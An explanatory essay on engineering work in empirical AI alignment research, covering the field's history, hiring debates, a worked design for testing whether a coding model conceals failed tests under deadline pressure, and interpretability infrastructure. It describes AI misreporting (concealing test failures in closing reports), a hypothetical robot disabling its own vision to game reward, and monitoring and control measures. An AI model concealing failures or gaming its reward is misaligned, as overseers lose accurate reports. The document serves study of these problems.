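# Engineering skills in empirical AI alignment research: the roles, the shortage and how demand has changed

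## What empirical alignment work is and why it began to need engineers

AI alignment is the effort to make an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. Empirical alignment research answers questions by running experiments on real models, while conceptual research relies on argument and mathematics. Empirical research grew quickly after 2020, and much of the work is engineering, such as writing the software that runs a model thousands of times, keeping the records and checking the results.

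Most of these experiments use language models. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) defines a language model as one that estimates how probable any sequence of tokens is, where a token is a word or a smaller unit of text. Developers set the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, by training it on very large collections of text. The trained model can write by producing one likely token after another. Chat assistants such as Claude were developed from such models.

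In an experiment on a model, as in most experiments, the researcher changes one thing, holds the rest fixed and measures the difference. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2021) tested whether a written introduction could make a model more helpful, honest and harmless. The researchers placed about 4,600 words of invented conversations with a well-behaved assistant before each test item and measured how often the model favoured the better of two answers. The introduction helped, especially with large models. It also made small models worse at other tasks, such as writing code, while large models did about as well as before. The design is simple, but carrying it out took seven language models, ranging from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each trained on 400 billion tokens.

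### Four kinds of work

Interpretability is the study of a model's internal computations to explain or predict its behaviour. It is similar to a doctor ordering a blood test rather than relying only on what the patient reports.

Control means measures that should prevent a model from causing serious harm even if it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues something its developers did not intend. Researchers can therefore work on control without settling whether a given model deserves trust. Many banks similarly require two employees to approve a large transfer, which protects the bank if one of them is a thief.

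Monitoring means having software or people check what a model writes and does for harmful or unauthorised behaviour. Card companies do something similar when their software flags an odd purchase and a clerk rings the customer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists real-time monitoring of AI agents, with the ability to intervene while an agent is running, among the field's priorities.

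Red-teaming is the search for inputs or situations in which a model or a safeguard fails, so that developers can fix the weakness. People can search by hand or with a program, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes both methods as current practice.

These areas of research overlap. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) includes proposals to use interpretability for red-teaming, where knowledge of a model's internals helps find weak points that tests of behaviour would miss. The survey also covers monitors that track a model's internal activity. According to Google DeepMind's document, a monitor that looks for anomalies inside a model can be useful even if no human can understand what it detects.

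### The conceptual phase

Alignment researchers have often called their field "pre-paradigmatic". The word goes back to the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, whose 1962 book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* described how sciences mature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Thomas Kuhn* explains that a paradigm, in the narrow sense, is a solved problem that a whole community accepts as a model of good work. It gives scientists new puzzles, methods for attacking them and a standard for judging solutions. Before a field has a paradigm, rival schools use different methods and theories and spend much of their energy arguing over fundamentals. Afterwards, most scientists solve puzzles and can reasonably expect each one to have an answer. This matters for hiring because puzzles are easier to divide among the members of a group than an argument over fundamentals is.

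The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, produced much of the early conceptual work. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out its programme in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They asked how to design an agent that reliably pursues the goals its makers give it, how to specify good goals formally, and how to ensure that the agent helps its programmers correct their mistakes. These questions included narrower mathematical problems. One, naturalized induction, is about how an agent can learn about a world that it is part of; the standard theory of ideal prediction assumes that the agent is outside the world and receives data through a channel. The research packet on MIRI's page of the same title contains six supporting papers, including one on corrigibility (designing a system that does not resist correction) and one on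 how a machine could learn what to value.

Soares and Fallenstein put theory first partly because of the history of computer chess. Nobody can search the full tree of possible games, but without the ideas of a game tree and of backtracking through it, a programmer could hardly justify confidence in any practical chess program. They wanted equivalent ideas for general intelligence. They also distrusted testing. They cite a 2002 experiment in which a search algorithm, given the task of making an oscillator, turned the tracks of its circuit board into a crude radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant would never have produced that solution. They reasoned that if a simple search could surprise its makers, a system more intelligent than its programmers could do far worse, and good behaviour in tests would not justify confidence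 in it.

This programme needed few engineers because there was little to build. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to understand what problem a system should solve and why a particular practical system would solve it, but they held that the second part had to wait until such systems existed. *A newcomer's guide to the technical AI safety field* notes that the pioneers began before deep learning, the training of large neural networks, had taken off. A later essay, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, complains that many alignment researchers do "blue-sky theory" with little connection to actual models. That criticism is fair for work done once capable models were available, but weak for work done in 2014.

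### The turn to experiments

The case for experiments predates large models. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) looked for problems "ready for experimentation today". They thought discussions of extreme scenarios tended to become speculative and imprecise, so they focused on accidents in machine learning, using a fictional office-cleaning robot as an example. The robot might knock over a vase because that is the faster route, or switch off its own vision if its reward depends on seeing no mess. It might disturb things its owners have no time to check, try a wet mop on an electrical socket, or carry habits from the office onto a factory floor where they are dangerous. The paper suggests experiments for each of these five problems, but it is mostly a list of things to try.

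Two years later, several teams were hiring engineers for this work. Catherine Olsson, a research engineer at Google Brain, wrote the guide *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018) with staff at 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. It starts from the premise that researchers can approach some safety questions with "concrete coding experiments" rather than abstract mathematics. Even MIRI was advertising for software engineers by then. The guide accompanied an interview with Olsson and Daniel Ziegler, an engineer on OpenAI's safety team. Ziegler had left a doctorate at Stanford and prepared for OpenAI's interview in six weeks, mostly by rebuilding published algorithms for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. He tested them on simple simulated tasks and Atari games, which suggests the scale at which a newcomer could practise in 2018.

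GPT-3 changed that scale. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presented a model from OpenAI with 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. For safety research, the way people could use the model mattered more than its size. Earlier models usually needed further training on thousands of examples for each new task, but GPT-3 could often do a task from a description in plain English, perhaps with a few examples. Researchers could now investigate a question about honesty or harm by prompting a general-purpose system and recording the result.

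The same paper shows how much engineering such a system required. Its list of contributions credits six people with making OpenAI's computing clusters run the largest models efficiently, and another with writing fast low-level code for the graphics chips. A programming error also limited which results the researchers could report. They had tried to remove test questions from the training text, but a bug made the filter fail on long documents such as books. Retraining the model was too expensive, so they had to leave out several benchmarks that turned out to overlap almost completely with the training data.

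A participant in the workshop behind *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) compared work at this scale to particle accelerator experiments, which need many people with different backgrounds. Safety researchers reacted to the new models within months. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) presented a new list of research problems and cited recent large-scale models as part of the reason. Askell and colleagues wrote that anyone who can address a problem directly needs a good excuse for not doing so, and that alignment researchers used to have one because no capable general-purpose AI was available to study. Their paper lists three people, including Andy Jones, as core infrastructure contributors and six as core research contributors.

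### Jones's argument

In November 2021 Jones published a short appeal to software engineers on behalf of Anthropic. It became a standard reference for the view that alignment research lacked engineers above all. Laid out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs like this:

1. Systems like GPT-3 plausibly already contain some of the faults that will matter in later, more dangerous systems.
2. Solving those faults in present models will plausibly help to solve their equivalents in later ones.
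3. Researchers can therefore test safety questions by experiment, where earlier they could only predict what might go wrong.
4. Such experiments run on large bodies of custom software, from hundreds of thousands to millions of lines of code, so that even a first prototype is an engineering problem.
5. Few people in AI safety had invested in that skill.
6. At Anthropic, a shortage of great engineers held back safety work, and several other organisations felt the same.
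7. Therefore great software engineers could contribute to alignment now, and should apply.

Anthropic drew no hard line between engineering and research jobs, and the appeal did not ask for people to tidy up after researchers. Jones pointed out that Tom Brown and Ben Mann, listed first and second on the GPT-3 paper, were both engineers. Jones did not claim that experiments should become the whole field.

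As a rough test, applicants could ask themselves whether they could add a feature to a major machine-learning library, or fix a serious bug in it, with a few weeks' work. Jones liked this test because it resembled the daily work. A second question asked for their thoughts on AI and the future, and a considered answer was enough to pass. The only firm requirements were great software engineering and being easy to get on with. Experience with distributed systems (software that runs across many machines at once), experience with numerical computing, and deep knowledge of a speciality such as security were all welcome. Jones estimated that someone with the right mathematics could learn enough machine learning in a few months.

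The evidence for the shortage is a recruiting employer's own account, and Jones gave no count of vacancies or rejected applicants. Some readers were puzzled because the meetups they attended in Boston and the San Francisco Bay Area seemed to consist mainly of software engineers. Jones answered that many engineers did not know of the need, many had the wrong background, and Anthropic wanted "very, very good" ones. Anthropic also expected staff to spend at least a quarter of their time in San Francisco, and Jones conceded that it lost some candidates as a result. So the 2021 shortage was of people who met a high standard and could work in a particular place, and there could still have been many interested programmers.

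### The objection that people do not add up

Nate Soares, co-author of the MIRI agenda, later argued that alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that a team four times as large would not finish in anything close to a quarter of the time. Soares saw each strong newcomer pursue a new direction, and one leading researcher's work hardly sped up another's. Soares had tried several times to get capable research leaders to work in the same direction and had failed.

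A deliberately crude model illustrates the worry. Suppose every leader's approach would succeed, but only after 30 years on that leader's own path. The first success then arrives 30 years after the first leader starts, whether two people are working or two hundred. Some readers replied by changing one assumption. If success on each path has a constant chance of arriving in any year, with an average wait of 30 years, then *n* independent paths have an expected wait of 30/*n* years for the first success. Ten leaders would need three years, the same as if their work added up perfectly. A mix of the two cases assumes that no path can succeed in its first 10 years and that each has a constant chance of success after that, with the average still 30 years. The expected wait is then 10 + 20/*n* years, which is 12 years for ten leaders and never less than 10 for any number. How much extra leaders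 help depends on how much of the work has to happen in sequence, and none of these models contains evidence about that.

The stacking argument is weaker for engineers than it seems. Engineers mostly join existing programmes, and Soares allowed that good support might double a leader's speed. In the crude model, that would cut the 30 years to 15.

Soares's other objection is more fundamental. Soares expects a "sharp left turn", a point at which a system's abilities become general but its alignment fails to generalise equally well, so that many of the safety properties its developers had established break. If so, repairing faults in today's models tells us little about the faults that will matter. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Soares still thinks the prospects are poor without some "science of artificial minds", but expects such a science to make AI more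 powerful well before it solves alignment, and on that view even a brilliant engineer could do harm by working on the wrong project.

Askell and colleagues had already addressed a version of this objection. They shared the concern that very capable systems may differ in kind from present ones, but still thought it best to start by aligning a model of current capability. Researchers could then study how the results change with model size, and if they kept failing, they would at least learn which problems were hardest.

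Their experiments also settled some smaller questions that argument had left open. Using their written introduction to make models better behaved reduced the ability of small models but hardly affected large ones. Models that learned from comparisons between answers did better than models that imitated good answers where quality comes in degrees, as with summaries, but generally not where an answer simply passes or fails. That second result seems hard to reach by argument alone. However, their largest model had 52 billion parameters, and a smooth trend up to that size cannot rule out the sudden break that Soares predicts at some much higher level of ability.

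Another reply to the stacking argument is that several groups now work on interpretability, and several on scalable oversight (supervising a system whose work people cannot fully check), so they can build on each other's results. In Kuhn's terms, these areas have begun to supply shared puzzles that more people can help solve, though Soares doubts that they are the right ones.

How much of Jones's argument holds therefore depends on the kind of alignment problem one expects. If dangerous behaviour develops gradually out of faults that present models already show, the claims about resemblance between present and future systems are sound, and experiments on today's models bear on the main problem. If it appears abruptly, with abilities that no present model has, those claims fail in the most important cases, and we learn mainly about the models tested. The claims about software and staffing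 do not depend on this, because experiments on large models needed a lot of code either way, and Anthropic wanted more people who could write it. A reader can accept that the laboratories were short of engineers in 2021 without accepting that alignment research was held back by a lack of them.

In February 2022, 80,000 Hours added a note to its 2018 guide saying that the need for software engineers seemed even greater than when the guide appeared. The note cited Jones, so it is weak as independent confirmation. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind has since told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that implementation holds his team back more than ideas do, but it would take evidence from other teams to know whether the 2021 shortage persists across the field.

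## Where the time goes in an alignment experiment

How much a shortage of engineers slows alignment research depends partly on how much of each project is engineering. Suppose a team spends 20 working days studying whether a coding model (a language model that writes and runs software) conceals failed tests more often when it has a deadline. Programmers write such tests to check that their code works. The day counts, concealment rates and prices in this example are invented but plausible.

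| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Main skill | Engineering days | Other days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | A worry about model behaviour | A claim that results could contradict | Research judgement | | 1 |
| Model access | An account and a budget | A fixed model with recorded settings | Knowledge of model interfaces | 1 | |
| Test environment | A real software project | A sealed copy that resets after each run | Systems engineering | 3 | |
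| Task writing | The hypothesis and the environment | Coding jobs, each with a test the model cannot fix | Programming knowledge, clear writing | | 3 |
| Run software | Tasks, environment, model | A program that carries out and records every run | Software engineering | 3 | |
| Automatic scoring | Records of runs | A verdict on each run | Programming, measurement | 3 | |
| Pilot | A small batch of tasks | Repairs and rough concealment rates | Close reading | | 2 |
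| Full run | Final tasks and code | More than a thousand scored runs | Operations | 1 | |
| Statistics | Scores | A difference with an error bar | Statistics | | 1 |
| Outside review | Draft, code and records | Corrections | Experience with similar experiments | | 2 |
| Total | | | | 11 | 9 |

### Building the test

The team must first decide what counts as concealment. A model that never ran the tests has no failure to conceal, so the team looks in the transcript (the full record of messages, commands and results) for a failure that the model saw and that its closing report omits or denies. The deadline is one added sentence saying that the release goes out in 30 minutes. Hypotheses tend to go wrong by being too loose. For example, almost any result would be consistent with "pressure makes models less honest". For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers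 on behalf of the research organisation Epoch AI. Six of them stressed the importance of planning and choosing hypotheses, although these seemed to take little time.

Model access needs care because providers sometimes update a model without changing its name. A team that runs one condition in March and the other in April may be comparing two different models. The team also has to choose the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. Setting it to zero makes results look steadier, but Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, an Anthropic paper on the statistics of model tests, advises against doing so merely to reduce noise. A model that conceals on 30% of attempts at a task might never do so at temperature zero. In one of Miller's examples, setting the temperature to zero triples the variation between questions.

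The test environment is a simulated workplace, here a sealed copy of a software project in which the model can edit files and run tests. Every run must start from an identical copy. A file left over from an earlier run can reveal the answer, and if a test fails only on some machines, the model has nothing to conceal on the machines where it passes.

Each task asks for a change, such as a new feature, while one test fails for a reason the model cannot fix, perhaps because it needs an unavailable service. Anthropic's job advertisement *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* lists writing scripts and prompts that produce evaluation questions as a typical project. Scripts can easily produce hundreds of copies of one task with only the names changed, which causes statistical problems. Vague wording is another common fault, because a model may read "get the tests passing" as permission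 to delete the failing test.

The run software starts each environment, carries messages between it and the model, executes the model's commands and saves the transcript. This is easy to write for ten runs, but with a thousand, machines crash, the provider refuses requests at busy times, and some runs exceed their time limit. If the software drops those runs without a warning, the team loses mainly the long ones, which may well be more common when the model has no deadline. For its *Research Engineer, Model Evaluations* role, Anthropic wants someone skilled at both systems engineering and experimental design, and counts experience managing thousands of experiments as an advantage.

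Scoring assigns a verdict to each transcript. A program can find the failure in the test log, but judging whether the closing report discloses it usually takes a second language model with written instructions. The team also needs some hand-labelled transcripts to measure how often the scorer is wrong.

### The pilot and the sample size

In the pilot, the team runs 40 tasks in each condition and reads every transcript. This is when they find most faults in the environment and the tasks. The usual mistake is to treat the pilot as the result. If 4 of 40 runs show concealment, the estimate is 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 4% to 23%.

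The pilot is good enough for planning the full run. Suppose the team wants to detect a rise from 10% to 15%. It accepts a 5% chance of announcing a difference when there is none, and it wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if the rise is real. (Statisticians call that second figure the power of a study.) If all the runs are independent, the number needed in each condition is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) / 0.05² ≈ 680

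The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. The middle bracket measures how much yes-or-no results vary at these rates, and 0.05 is the difference to detect. Because the formula divides by the square of that difference, small effects take many more runs to detect. Telling 10% from 12.5% takes about 2,500 runs per condition.

Suppose the full run then shows exactly 10% and 15%. The standard error of the difference, an estimate of how far it typically strays from the true value by chance, is 1.8 percentage points. The usual error bar, a 95% confidence interval, extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the difference, so it runs from 1.5 to 8.5 points. The deadline probably matters, but the team still cannot say whether its effect is small or large.

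### When 680 runs are too few

A team short of time might write 20 tasks and run each one 34 times per condition, which also makes 680 runs. But the team wants to learn about coding work in general and has sampled only 20 examples of it. If one task makes concealment easy, its 34 runs will tend to be skewed in the same direction.

Miller treats a test's questions as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. When the questions come in related groups, the analyst has to account for the grouping, and the correction can be large. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. For an Anthropic model's score on DROP, Miller calculated a standard error of 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 from the ordinary formula.

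Miller's formula for sample size separates the sources of chance:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / δ²

Here n is the number of tasks, K is the number of times the team runs each task in each condition, and δ is the difference to detect. σ_A² and σ_B² measure how much the outcome varies between runs of the same task, without and with the deadline respectively. ω² measures how much the deadline's true effect varies from task to task. Running each task more times reduces the contribution of the σ terms but not that of ω².

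The table below applies this to the example, with two more assumptions: differences between tasks account for a fifth of the variation in each condition, and a task's concealment rates with and without the deadline have a correlation of 0.8.

| Different tasks | Runs of each task per condition | Total runs per condition | Smallest difference detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 576 | 1 | 576 | 5.0 points |
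| 84 | 10 | 840 | 5.0 points |
| 20 | 34 | 680 | 7.5 points |
| 20 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 6.0 points |

With only 20 tasks, the team cannot reliably detect a five-point effect, no matter how many times it runs them. With 576 tasks, it needs fewer runs than the 680 calculated earlier, because both conditions use the same tasks and an unusually tempting task raises both rates. Miller recommends this paired comparison where practical. If the two conditions used different tasks, ten runs of each task would require 192 tasks per condition instead of 84.

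Repeats are still useful because they cost money, while new tasks take days of somebody's work, and 84 good tasks may be a more realistic target than 576. In a worked example with less noise than this one, Miller calculates that detecting a three-point difference between two models takes about 970 questions, and concludes that new tests should contain at least 1,000.

### The full run and the review

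By this point the team should have stopped changing the tasks and the code. It then starts the runs, with the two conditions mixed in random order. Not everyone gets this far. In one consultancy's work trial, the weakest attempts stopped before the final evaluation.

Suppose the team has written 680 tasks and runs each once under each of two conditions, for 1,360 runs. Each run takes 30 steps. At every step the model reads about 13,300 tokens of instructions, code and earlier messages, and writes 500. That makes roughly 400,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens per run. At $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the runs cost about $1,940. Scoring adds about $110 if a second model reads 25,000 tokens of each transcript and writes a 300-token verdict. If each run lasts 20 minutes, the total is about 450 machine-hours, or nine hours with 50 runs at once.

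The bill of $2,050 is small by current standards. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October, at list prices. (A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and corrects software over many steps.) The bill is also small compared with wages. Anthropic's advertisement for an evaluations engineer offers $300,000 to $405,000 a year, so 20 days of that person's time costs about $26,000 to $35,000. In experiments that train a large model, the bill can exceed the wages.

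The analysis takes a day if the team chose its measure in advance. A team that tries five independent measures afterwards has about a 23% chance of finding at least one statistically significant difference by chance.

Outside reviewers need the code and transcripts as well as the draft. With only the draft, they can check the reasoning but have to trust the numbers. The checklist in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) is a reasonable minimum for error bars: authors should state which sources of variation the bars cover, how they calculated them and what they assumed, and should avoid symmetrical bars that extend to impossible values. A symmetrical bar for one concealment in 100 runs, for instance, would extend from about −1% to 3%.

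### Silent errors

A silent error is harder to notice than a crash because the program keeps running and produces a believable wrong number. One researcher quoted in Owen's shorter write-up, *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024), considered bugs that raise no error message much harder to fix. The faulty filter that let test questions into GPT-3's training text was a bug of this kind. Similar errors occur in mathematics. OpenAI released a set of mathematical results on October 6, 2026 and withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

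In the deadline experiment, the scorer is the most likely place for such an error. Suppose its instructions require an explicit statement that a test failed. Under a deadline the model writes tersely, and some reports end with "39/40 green", which the scorer marks as concealment even though it is honest. Say the true concealment rate is 10% in both conditions, and the scorer wrongly flags 2% of honest reports without the deadline and 8% with it. The measured rates are then 11.8% and 17.2%. With 680 runs per condition, this false five-point effect is statistically significant, and more runs would only make the team more confident in it.

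Scoring errors that are equally common in both conditions tend to make real effects harder to detect. If the scorer misses 20% of true concealments and wrongly flags 5% of honest reports, true rates of 10% and 15% appear as 12.5% and 16.25%. Detecting that smaller gap takes about 1,370 runs per condition, twice as many as would be needed without scoring errors.

Reading transcripts catches the "39/40 green" problem. The scorer would flag about 80 runs without the deadline and 117 with it, and a person could read them all in a day or two. About 12 of the first group and 49 of the second would turn out to be honest. It helps if the reader does not know which condition each transcript came from. Reading only flagged transcripts would miss any concealment the scorer missed, so the reader also needs a sample of the unflagged ones.

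Other checks take little work once the run software exists. The team can write its own reports, varying in honesty and length, and see whether the scorer gets them right. It can run the no-deadline condition twice and compare the two batches, which should usually show no difference. It can add a neutral sentence of the same length as the deadline sentence, in case any extra text changes the model's behaviour. It should also look at the exact text that reached the model, because a fault that removes the deadline sentence would make it look as if deadlines do not matter. It can find dropped runs by comparing the number started with the number saved, and search for identical transcripts to see whether the software has been copying a stored answer instead of querying the model again.

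People tend to do these checks when a result surprises them, so a bug that produces the expected result is more likely to be published.

### What faster engineering can achieve

Engineering takes 11 of the 20 days. If better tools or more skilled people make it five times faster, it takes 2.2 days and the whole project takes 11.2. The general formula is:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the engineering share of the time and s is the factor by which engineering gets faster. With p = 0.55 and s = 5, the project is about 1.8 times faster. Even if engineering took no time at all, the other nine days would remain, so the speed-up can never exceed 20/9, or about 2.2.

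These results depend on what counts as engineering. Much of the pilot is bug-hunting, and counting its two days as engineering raises p to 0.65 and the limit to about 2.9. Some engineering tasks also speed up more than others. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI estimates its agents succeed without human help at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks in writing the code that serves models to users. If the tools in the example speed up all the engineering except the three days on the test environment, the project takes 13.6 days, a speed-up of about 1.5. Checking can also take longer. All four of Owen's interviewees who discussed reliability said that somebody would have to inspect an unreliable AI's work.

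The formula describes one project whose stages follow one another. In a team with several projects, some people can build while others plan or review, and a different formula applies:

team output = min(ideas, builds, reviews)

Each term is the number of projects per quarter that the team could complete at that stage. Suppose it has 12 ideas worth testing, can build 4 experiments and can review 6. It finishes 4 projects because building is the bottleneck. If building becomes five times faster, capacity at that stage rises to 20 experiments, but the team can still review only 6, so its output rises by half. If the team had only 3 good ideas a quarter, faster building would not increase output.

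OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) similarly argues that the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the bottlenecks, and that computing power is also a limit. In the 20-day example, engineering falls from 55% of the project to 20% once it is five times faster.

The minimum formula probably underestimates what a real team can produce. Engineers with spare time can help with reviews, and when experiments take little effort, a team can try an idea instead of arguing about it for a week. Still, if drafts wait a month for review, the team needs more review capacity, not a sixth engineer.

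### How research engineers actually spend their time

No published study measures how alignment research engineers divide their hours between building, planning and checking, so the share p in the speed-up formula is a guess.

Owen's interviews are the closest evidence about AI research. All eight participants described engineering and debugging as time-consuming. One thought that a model able to implement well-defined experiments would automate work that takes up 60% of their time. Another estimated that debugging, broadly defined, took up about 70% of their coding time. But Owen mainly recruited people who build or improve models, and these were rough estimates given in one-hour conversations. Such estimates can be very inaccurate. Participants in an early-2025 study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, overestimated AI's effect on their task times by an average of 40 percentage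 points (METR, 2026).

More recent work has classified research tasks without measuring how long people spend on them. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty tasks in six phases, from deciding what to work on to communicating results, and rates how far AI automates each one. OpenAI used those phases to sort the tokens its coding agents produced, which measures machine activity. Its November report counts workweeks of human effort, but by research area rather than by task. Contributions to safety and alignment rose 77% from January to September. OpenAI calls the tally a proxy for where researchers directed their effort, and it doesn't distinguish a week of programming from a week of reading.

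Better figures exist for software developers in general. DX, a company that studies developers' productivity, summarises a survey of 484 developers. They spent 12% of their week on communication and meetings, 11% on coding, 9% on debugging, 6% on designing systems and 5% on reviewing code.

If alignment engineers resembled these developers, and only coding and debugging got faster, p would be 0.2 and no tool could make a project more than 1.25 times faster. With the 60% estimate from Owen's interviews, the limit would be 2.5 times. Owen suggested measuring the time researchers spend on each task as a next step, and a month of time logs from a few alignment teams would narrow that range considerably.

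## Building interpretability experiments

A team can run something like the deadline experiment with only the text that goes into a model and the text that comes out. Interpretability researchers also need the numbers that the model computes in between, which they call activations. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers for every token. An engineer can copy these lists while the model runs, or overwrite some of the numbers and see how the answer changes.

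Copying activations soon becomes a storage problem. If a model has 50 layers and each produces 4,000 two-byte numbers per token, 100 million tokens of text yield 40 terabytes (TB) of activations.

### From activations to features

The numbers are also hard to interpret. A neuron is a single unit of the network, and its activation is one number. In the Latent Space interview *The Utility of Interpretability*, Emmanuel Ameisen of Anthropic says that most neurons in language models make little sense on their own. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept corresponds to a mixture of neurons. Ameisen gives the example of two neurons that represent five concepts. If the two activations are coordinates on a sheet of paper, the concepts can be five directions, like the spokes of a wheel, and neither coordinate alone identifies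 a concept.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to recover these directions. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, define it in two steps:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x is the list of activations for one token. The encoder (W_enc and b_enc) turns x into a much longer list f, and the function σ sets most entries of f to zero. The decoder (W_dec and b_dec) rebuilds an approximation x̂ from the entries that remain. Training adjusts both parts to make this quantity small:

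‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of non-zero entries in f)

The first term is the error in the rebuilt list. The second term rises with each active entry of f, and λ sets its weight. Each entry of f is a feature, which ideally is active on one recognisable subject. Researchers don't have to label examples in advance. Ameisen's colleagues found a feature in Claude for the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they held it at a high value, the model mentioned the bridge whatever the question.

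### Shuffling 100 terabytes

Anthropic's interpretability team published its first results with this method in 2023, on a small model. In 2024 the team found tens of millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, which is several orders of magnitude larger. Anthropic's 2024 appeal to engineers, *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability*, describes what the work involved.

One problem was shuffling the training data. Neighbouring tokens come from the same document, so an autoencoder trained on them in sequence could learn patterns that reflect only their order. At first the data fitted on one graphics chip (GPU) and was trivial to shuffle. But by the 2023 paper, the team had 100 billion data points of 1 KB each, or 100 TB.

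The team's first solution was quick to write. It chose a random order for the whole dataset and divided the output among jobs, which are copies of a program running on separate machines. Each job read all the data but wrote only the points in its share. For example, 1,000 jobs writing 100 GB each would read 1,000 × 100 TB, or 100 petabytes (PB), to write 100 TB. The shuffle took hours at first and later days.

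The replacement is more like dealing cards into piles. Anthropic's example assumes that a job can hold 100 GB in memory and writes 100 files of 1 GB. With 1,000 jobs and 100 TB, it works like this:

1. Each job reads its own 100 GB, shuffles it in memory and deals it into 100 files. File number 1 from every job together make a pile of 1 TB, which will become the first hundredth of the finished dataset. There are 100 such piles, and the points inside each one still need shuffling.
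2. The jobs repeat the procedure within each pile. Ten jobs share a pile of 1 TB, and each deals its 100 GB into 100 files. Files with the same number now make a pile of 10 GB, and there are 10,000 of these.
3. A pile of 10 GB fits in one job's memory. A job loads it, shuffles it completely and writes it out. Joined end to end, the piles are the shuffled dataset.

Two passes would not be enough at these settings, because after one round of dealing the piles are still ten times too big for one machine. Each extra pass multiplies the limit by 100, so two passes can handle 10 TB and three can handle 1 PB.

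| | Every job reads everything | Three passes |
|---|---|---|
| Read by each job | 100 TB | 300 GB |
| Read by all 1,000 jobs | 100 PB | 300 TB |
| Written by all 1,000 jobs | 100 TB | 300 TB |
| Reading time at 1 GB per second per job | 28 hours | 5 minutes |

The jobs read about 333 times less data but write three times as much, so total traffic falls by a factor of about 167.

An engineer could also shuffle 100 TB in two passes by splitting the data into 1,000 files at each pass, but would then have to keep track of a million files of 100 MB each. The shuffle is not perfectly random, because each job sends exactly a million of its 100 million points to every pile. In a truly random shuffle that number would vary by about a thousand, but the difference should not affect training. Anthropic concedes that better methods exist, but with this one the team no longer had to think about shuffling.

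### Pages that a researcher can browse

A trained autoencoder produces features without names. To find out what a feature stands for, a researcher reads passages on which it is active, and somebody has to build the software that finds those passages. Anthropic's pipeline searched 100 million tokens for examples of millions of features. A table recording how active each of ten million features was on every token would have a quadrillion entries, so the team designed the pipeline to keep only a small part of it.

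Each of the first jobs processes one slice of the text for one group of features. For each feature, the job keeps the tokens with the highest activations, plus ten times as many random tokens on which the feature is active at all. The random tokens are included because the strongest examples can mislead. For example, a feature that peaks on "Paris" might also be weakly active on every other capital city. Later jobs, split only by feature, merge the lists from all the slices.

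Researchers also want to see how active the feature is on the words around each example. One feature's examples are scattered across the whole dataset, so a job that handled a group of features could not easily read only the data it needed. The team added a regrouping step in which jobs split by text copy the stored activations that each group of features needs into a separate file. Jobs split by feature then read only their own files, calculate the surrounding activations and save them in a format that the team's website can display.

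Errors can also go unnoticed here. If a programmer miscounts positions by one, every page will highlight the word next to the right one, but many pages will still look plausible.

Anthropic's interpretability team had 18 people at the time and was looking for at least five senior engineers and two managers. Its early papers had needed relatively little engineering, but the team now expected engineering to be one of its major bottlenecks. Because many research ideas fail, the team did not put much work into the infrastructure for an idea until experiments showed promise. By that rule, the crude shuffle was sensible while nobody knew whether sparse autoencoders would work, even if people later had to wait days because of it.

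Like Jones's appeal, this is a recruiting employer's account of its own needs. Ameisen argues similarly, from a researcher's perspective, that having an idea is often easier than getting an experiment to run and interpreting it correctly. The most productive people, in Ameisen's view, are quick at checking their own ideas. But Ameisen adds that newcomers can study small open models on a laptop. Large models and large collections of features are what require heavy engineering.

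### Circuits and bigger collections

Features show which concepts are active, but not how one leads to another. In March 2025 Anthropic published two papers on circuit tracing, which follows influence from feature to feature. It uses a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that imitates the calculation inside part of a layer instead of rebuilding a list of activations. A cross-layer transcoder does this for all layers together, so a feature in an early layer can contribute directly to the output of later ones. For a given prompt, the software lists the active features, estimates how much each affects the others and the next token, and discards the weak ones, leaving a graph for researchers to read. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* estimates that understanding the circuits takes a few hours of human effort, even for a prompt of a few dozen words.

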